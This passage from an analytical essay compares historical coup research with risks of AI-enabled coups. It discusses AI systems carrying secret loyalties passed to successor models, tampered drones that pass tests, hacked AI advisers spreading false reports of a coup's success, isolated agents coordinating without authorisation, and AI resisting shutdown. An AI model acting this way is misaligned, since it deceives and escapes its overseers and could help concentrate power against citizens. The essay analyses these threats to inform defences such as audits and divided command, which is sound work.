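Many AI-enabled coups would also fall outside the usual definition of a coup. Of the five imaginary takeovers Forethought describes, Powell and Thyne would count only the two in which officers or the head of a government AI project overthrow the country's leader. They would exclude two as self-coups because a head of state removes the checks on his own power. They would also exclude the fifth, in which a company's chief executive takes over with an army of tiny drones, because he does not belong to the state. The findings about past coups therefore apply most directly to the danger from officers and officials.

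### Loyal AI, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Even dictators need supporters, who can refuse an order, delay it or warn others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, argue that AI could remove this check if it became better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and if governments used it in place of people. They identify three risk factors.

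One risk factor is AI that is loyal to the leaders of an institution. In one example, a government facing a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never decide which takes priority, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order. War makes such mistakes more likely because a government that fears defeat has less time for testing and debate. A pandemic or natural disaster could have the same effect on civilian agencies if a leader deployed AI under emergency powers.

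Another risk factor is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the government while advancing the interests of someone else, most likely an executive at a leading AI company. The executive could order the company's AI systems to build the loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on until the military bought a system that had it. Researchers have already trained models to hide a behaviour until a particular signal appears, but Forethought judged in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover.

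*AI Integrity* (2026) likewise places sophisticated secret loyalties among the attacks that are harder to carry out. It also warns that foreign states might tamper with military AI so that a drone, for example, passes its tests but never fires on targets with the enemy's markings. Such a drone could help lose a war, but it would be less useful to a coup plotter, who needs forces that obey him or at least leave him alone.

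The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, when a few people control AI much more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to plan a coup, break into military networks or design weapons in secret. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release, reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. This is plausible, but disruption is only part of a coup, because someone who shuts down a ministry's computers still has to get its officials to follow his orders.

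These risk factors can reinforce one another. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to create secret loyalties that auditors with weaker tools would miss. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that hacking is an unusually attractive way to attack automated forces, because the attacker can take control of them as well as disable them.

US policy in 2026 gives some support to the argument about haste. The Department of War memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It tells officials to weigh risks as they would in wartime, and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. It also calls for the forces to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to check them for hidden loyalties.

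The memorandum requires new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". This does not permit a coup, which is unlawful, but it does stop suppliers from adding stricter limits to their contracts, a safeguard Forethought had recommended. It also makes it matter more who decides whether an order is lawful. Davidson discusses the downsides of AI that is loyal to the law in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). One downside, described in his earlier report with Finnveden and Hadshar, is that a plotter could exploit a legal loophole that human soldiers would never take seriously.

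The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, mentions an estimated likelihood of about 10% over the next 30 years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 0.35% a year. Coup attempts occurred in 1% to 2% of country-years in the 2010s, but this rate is hardly comparable because it comes from counting events, while the 10% estimate is a judgement about something that has never happened.

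Critics have questioned both the proposed remedies for AI-enabled coups and the priority given to preventing them. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, suggested that leaders could use the threat of a coup to justify putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. The commenter raised this as a possibility without endorsing it, but rulers have often used alleged plots this way. Another dispute was whether the small number of people working on AI-enabled coups is enough reason to focus on them if a takeover by AI itself would be ten times as bad. The answer depends partly on the remedy, because audits for secret loyalties might also reveal misaligned systems, but other measures against coups could make a takeover by AI more likely.

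Power could also become concentrated gradually, through rising inequality or a decline in people's ability to understand events. No dataset of coups would record this, and the findings about defeat and armies have little bearing on it.

### Defeat and battlefield losses

Officers may turn against a leader after a defeat because they hold him responsible. This would hardly change if AI had planned the campaign, since someone would still have chosen to fight and to trust the system. Officers might even blame the leader mainly for deciding to use AI. Shortages helped turn soldiers against their governments in Sierra Leone in 1992 and Mali in 2012, and the supply failure imagined in *Signals in the Noise* would leave troops with the same complaint.

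After a defeat, a leader could try to blame the company that made the AI, much as Nasser blamed his high command in 1967. This might be safer than blaming generals, because a software company normally has no troops. But if the company's systems ran the army, the leader would be accusing the people best placed to overthrow him.

Wars between states seem to make coup attempts less likely while the fighting lasts, partly because they send units to the front and break up groups of officers. Automation would probably weaken this protection. Robots at the front, like soldiers there, could not seize the capital, but two or three plotters who control military software could work from anywhere, and casualties would rarely separate them.

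A government threatened by rebels may have to build up an army that is then strong enough to overthrow it. War could create a similar danger by leading a state to deploy an AI force in a hurry, before anyone has settled whose orders it should obey.

Much of the effect of battlefield losses on coup risk seems to come from soldiers' fear of death, which has no obvious counterpart in AI systems. If a drone is lost, its operators can load the same software into another. An AI system might resist being shut down for other reasons, but it would then be acting on its own, and there is no reason to expect a losing war to cause this.

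In the earlier example of a plotter's choice, a civil war reduced the value of leaving things as they were from 0 to −40, so soldiers would accept a 30% chance of success instead of 50%. If machines took most of the casualties and the value fell only to −10, soldiers would need a 45% chance, and 55 of the 100 conspiracies would go ahead instead of 70. These numbers are invented, and they assume that automation doesn't change a plot's chance of success.

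Officers would have other reasons to attempt a coup. They can lose promotions, money and influence in a losing war even if only machines are destroyed, and they can lose their posts in a peace settlement. Junior officers would have fewer comrades to avenge and fewer troops to lead, while senior officers and ministers would still control the systems. Wartime coups might therefore come less often from political outsiders and more often from insiders. This is only a reasonable guess, because Sudduth's evidence on how the two groups behave comes from just 40 coups.

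### State weakness

Coups have been more common in poor countries, but the countries with the most advanced AI are rich. Davidson told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that most successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century took place outside mature democracies. He also expects AI to create new weaknesses in the armed forces. If he is right, income will predict coup risk less well, because the countries that can best afford automated forces will also be the most exposed to their dangers.

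AI could also weaken what has protected rich democracies from coups. A general strike helped defeat the German coup of 1920, but Forethought argues that strikes would achieve much less if AI could do the strikers' work. By the same reasoning, strikes should worry business owners less, which would weaken one of the links that Gläßel and colleagues propose between strikes and coups.

A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies might also have less reason to please its citizens. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that depend on income from oil or minerals become less accountable. Such income would make office more valuable to anyone thinking of seizing it.

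AI could increase state capacity, which might raise or lower the risk of a coup. With cheap AI labour, a government could enforce laws that it now lacks the staff to enforce, and it might detect more plots. But whoever overthrew that government would gain the same powers. Researchers have barely measured how state capacity affects coups in states staffed by humans, so there is no established effect to extend to AI.

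A state could also be weak in a new way, by relying on systems that it cannot inspect or replace. According to Washington Technology, Anthropic's staff could not tell how the military was using their tools, and learned only afterwards that planners had used them for a raid into Venezuela in January 2026. The military was relying on a model without confirmation from Anthropic that it could reliably compile lists of targets.

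A measure of this kind of weakness has to avoid the circularity that Belkin and Schofer warned about. If a state counts as weak because plotters could use its AI against it, weakness cannot explain why they succeed. Better measures would be how many months a government needs to replace a supplier, or what share of planted flaws its inspectors find.

### Earlier coups

One coup may lead to another because soldiers who learn that coups succeed stop defending the government. An automated army would lack this mechanism, one of several behind the coup trap, unless its training or instructions led it to support the likely winner. Its human commanders could still learn from past coups.

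Forethought expects an AI-enabled coup to make further coups less likely, the opposite of a coup trap, because the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with loyal AI systems. He might then stay in power indefinitely. This would matter a great deal if it were possible, since dictators have often fallen to members of their own ruling group.

The new ruler would be this safe only if his control were complete. If he had taken power through a flaw in military software, someone else might later find the same flaw. A secret loyalty passed from one generation of AI to the next could also survive a failed coup, just as divisions in an army can outlast any one group of plotters. But a government that found the flaw could repair every copy of the software within days, while reforming an army may take years.

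### Rival forces and rival suppliers

Rival armed forces make coups harder because plotters have to win over organisations that distrust one another. The nearest counterpart is buying military AI from several independent companies, as Forethought recommends. A secret loyalty in one company's systems would then not affect the other companies' systems.

Independent suppliers resemble rival forces only if their systems do not fail together. Suppose a government uses three systems, and a plotter has a 10% chance of taking over each one. If their flaws are unrelated, his chance of taking over all three is 0.1%. If half of each system's risk comes from a flaw shared by all three, his chance is about 5%, or 50 times as high. The effective number of organisations, which Powell used to measure counterbalancing, would be 3 in both cases.

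Forethought gives a reason to expect weapons from different manufacturers to share flaws. If one company's AI became much better than the rest at designing weapons, competing defence contractors would all have to use it. The AI might reuse the same techniques and software in most of its designs, especially if the work was rushed. Buying drones from five manufacturers would then give less protection against shared flaws than it seemed to.

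GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini in December 2025. Versions of Grok and ChatGPT were added later so that users could get "a first, second and third opinion", according to *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, from the Air Force's Personnel Center. A second opinion helps if one model gives bad advice, but these models share a platform and do not stop one another from acting, whereas a rival force might stop another force. According to CIGI, Anthropic had long been the only AI company allowed on classified networks, where much of the most sensitive work is done.

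The Department of War also wants its AI systems built so that one company's component can replace another's. This would make it easier to drop a supplier that the government no longer trusted. Using several suppliers could make the military less effective, as human forces with rival commands often fail to work together in battle, and interchangeable components might reduce this problem. But standard connections between systems could become a weakness they all share.

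Having several suppliers offers little protection against a ruler if every company trains its AI to obey him. Forethought therefore also recommends dividing command, so that nobody can direct enough military AI to stage a coup alone. This is closer to how rival commands in an army protect a ruler from his officers, but it also protects the constitution from the ruler.

AI might also weaken the trade-off between loyalty and military skill. Rulers who choose officers for their loyalty often get poor commanders, but an AI system could in principle be both obedient and skilled. A ruler could then protect himself from his officers without weakening his forces, and would have one less reason to share control of them.

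The risk of a coup may be especially high while machines are replacing soldiers. A new rival force can provoke officers to attempt a coup before that force is ready, and officers who expect AI to take over their posts would have a similar motive while they still command troops. According to MeriTalk, Eubank describes AI as a way to strengthen his workforce without replacing people, and officers who believe this have less reason to worry about losing their posts.

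### Coordination

A coup is hard to organise because each unit has to guess what the others will do. Automated forces could remove much of this difficulty. If one person controlled the software of three units, all three would join his coup at once. He would also need fewer accomplices, which would make the plot less likely to leak. If each plotter has a 5% chance of giving the plot away, the chance that at least one does so is about 64% with 20 plotters and about 10% with two.

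Some successful coups have needed very few active participants. Forethought cites 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981. It also cites 150 soldiers who overthrew Gabon's president, Léon M'Ba, but French troops restored him within days, so that attempt would count as a failure under Powell and Thyne's rules. Such small groups can win only if the rest of the army does not intervene. A plotter might therefore need to control only a few automated units, if he could keep the others idle.

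AI could also affect what human officers expect each other to do. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army uses the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell everyone that the coup has already won broad support. In the three-unit game described earlier, a unit stayed loyal if it thought each of the others had a 50% chance of joining the coup, but joined if it thought the chance was 60%. A false report that raised every unit's estimate from 50% to 60% would change the outcome.

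Real officers would be harder to persuade because they could telephone one another, watch television or consult a different AI model, and many would distrust an adviser that suddenly recommended treason. The plotters in Turkey in 2016 announced on national television that they had succeeded, but their coup failed. The danger would be greatest if officers relied on one AI system for most of their information and the plotters cut their other communications.

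AI agents might also coordinate without human direction. If agents meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, some of them could join in an action that nobody had authorised. This would be an AI-enabled coup only if people were using the agents to seize power. But a government could then no longer rely on splitting its AI into separate units to prevent agents from acting together. If only some of the agents joined in, a plotter also could not rely on them all to act alike.

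If automated forces become easy to direct, different people may plot coups. Ministers, suppliers and elite officers would probably control military AI, and elite officers succeed in coup attempts far more often than combat officers. Attempts might then become rarer but more likely to succeed, so a fall in the number of attempts would not show that governments had become safer.

### The factors compared

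The table gives the most likely direction of change for each mechanism, judging from how the mechanism works. Nobody has measured these changes in a state that depends on AI.

| Measured factor | Human mechanism | In a state that depends on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by another state | Officers blame the leader | Persists while people hold command |
| Ongoing war between states | Fighting scatters troops and plotters | Protection weakens |
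| Battlefield losses | Soldiers fear death | Weakens as machines replace soldiers |
| Battlefield losses | Officers blame the leader | Persists |
| State weakness | Weak civil society and disputed legitimacy give plotters an opening | Unknown; low income may predict less |
| Earlier coups | Soldiers expect the next coup to succeed | Weakens; reverses if the new ruler has full control |
| Counterbalancing | Rival forces resist or distrust plotters | Protection persists only if systems fail independently and command is divided |
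| Coordination | Units wait to see who will win | Obstacle weakens if one person can direct many systems |

### A state that no dataset contains

The main objection to all of these comparisons is that no coup dataset contains a state whose forces could act without soldiers. In every recorded coup, people had to carry the weapons or agree not to use them, so a regression cannot estimate the effect of replacing them with machines. Findings about human armies do not always hold from one region to another, and automation would be a much larger change than a change of region.

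A mechanism can carry over to a state that relies on AI even when the size of its effect does not. Blame for a defeat requires only a leader and officers who can act against him, and such a state may still have both, but fear of death in combat can play a role only if the state still has human soldiers. Identifying what each mechanism requires shows which findings might still apply, but not how large their effects would be. For example, it would be a mistake to apply Bell and Sudduth's estimate for civil wars to a country whose drones do most of the fighting.

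This reply is more convincing for the near future than for a fully automated army. As long as people command the forces and check the work of AI agents, most of the human mechanisms remain, and AI gradually adds to them or weakens them. For an army without soldiers, the comparison only suggests what to look for.

Researchers can test some of the links before any such army exists. They could check whether one attack defeats AI systems from several suppliers, and whether independent auditors can find a loyalty that a developer has planted. In a war game, they could give officers a false report that a coup has succeeded, some from an AI adviser and others from a colleague, and compare how many in each group join.
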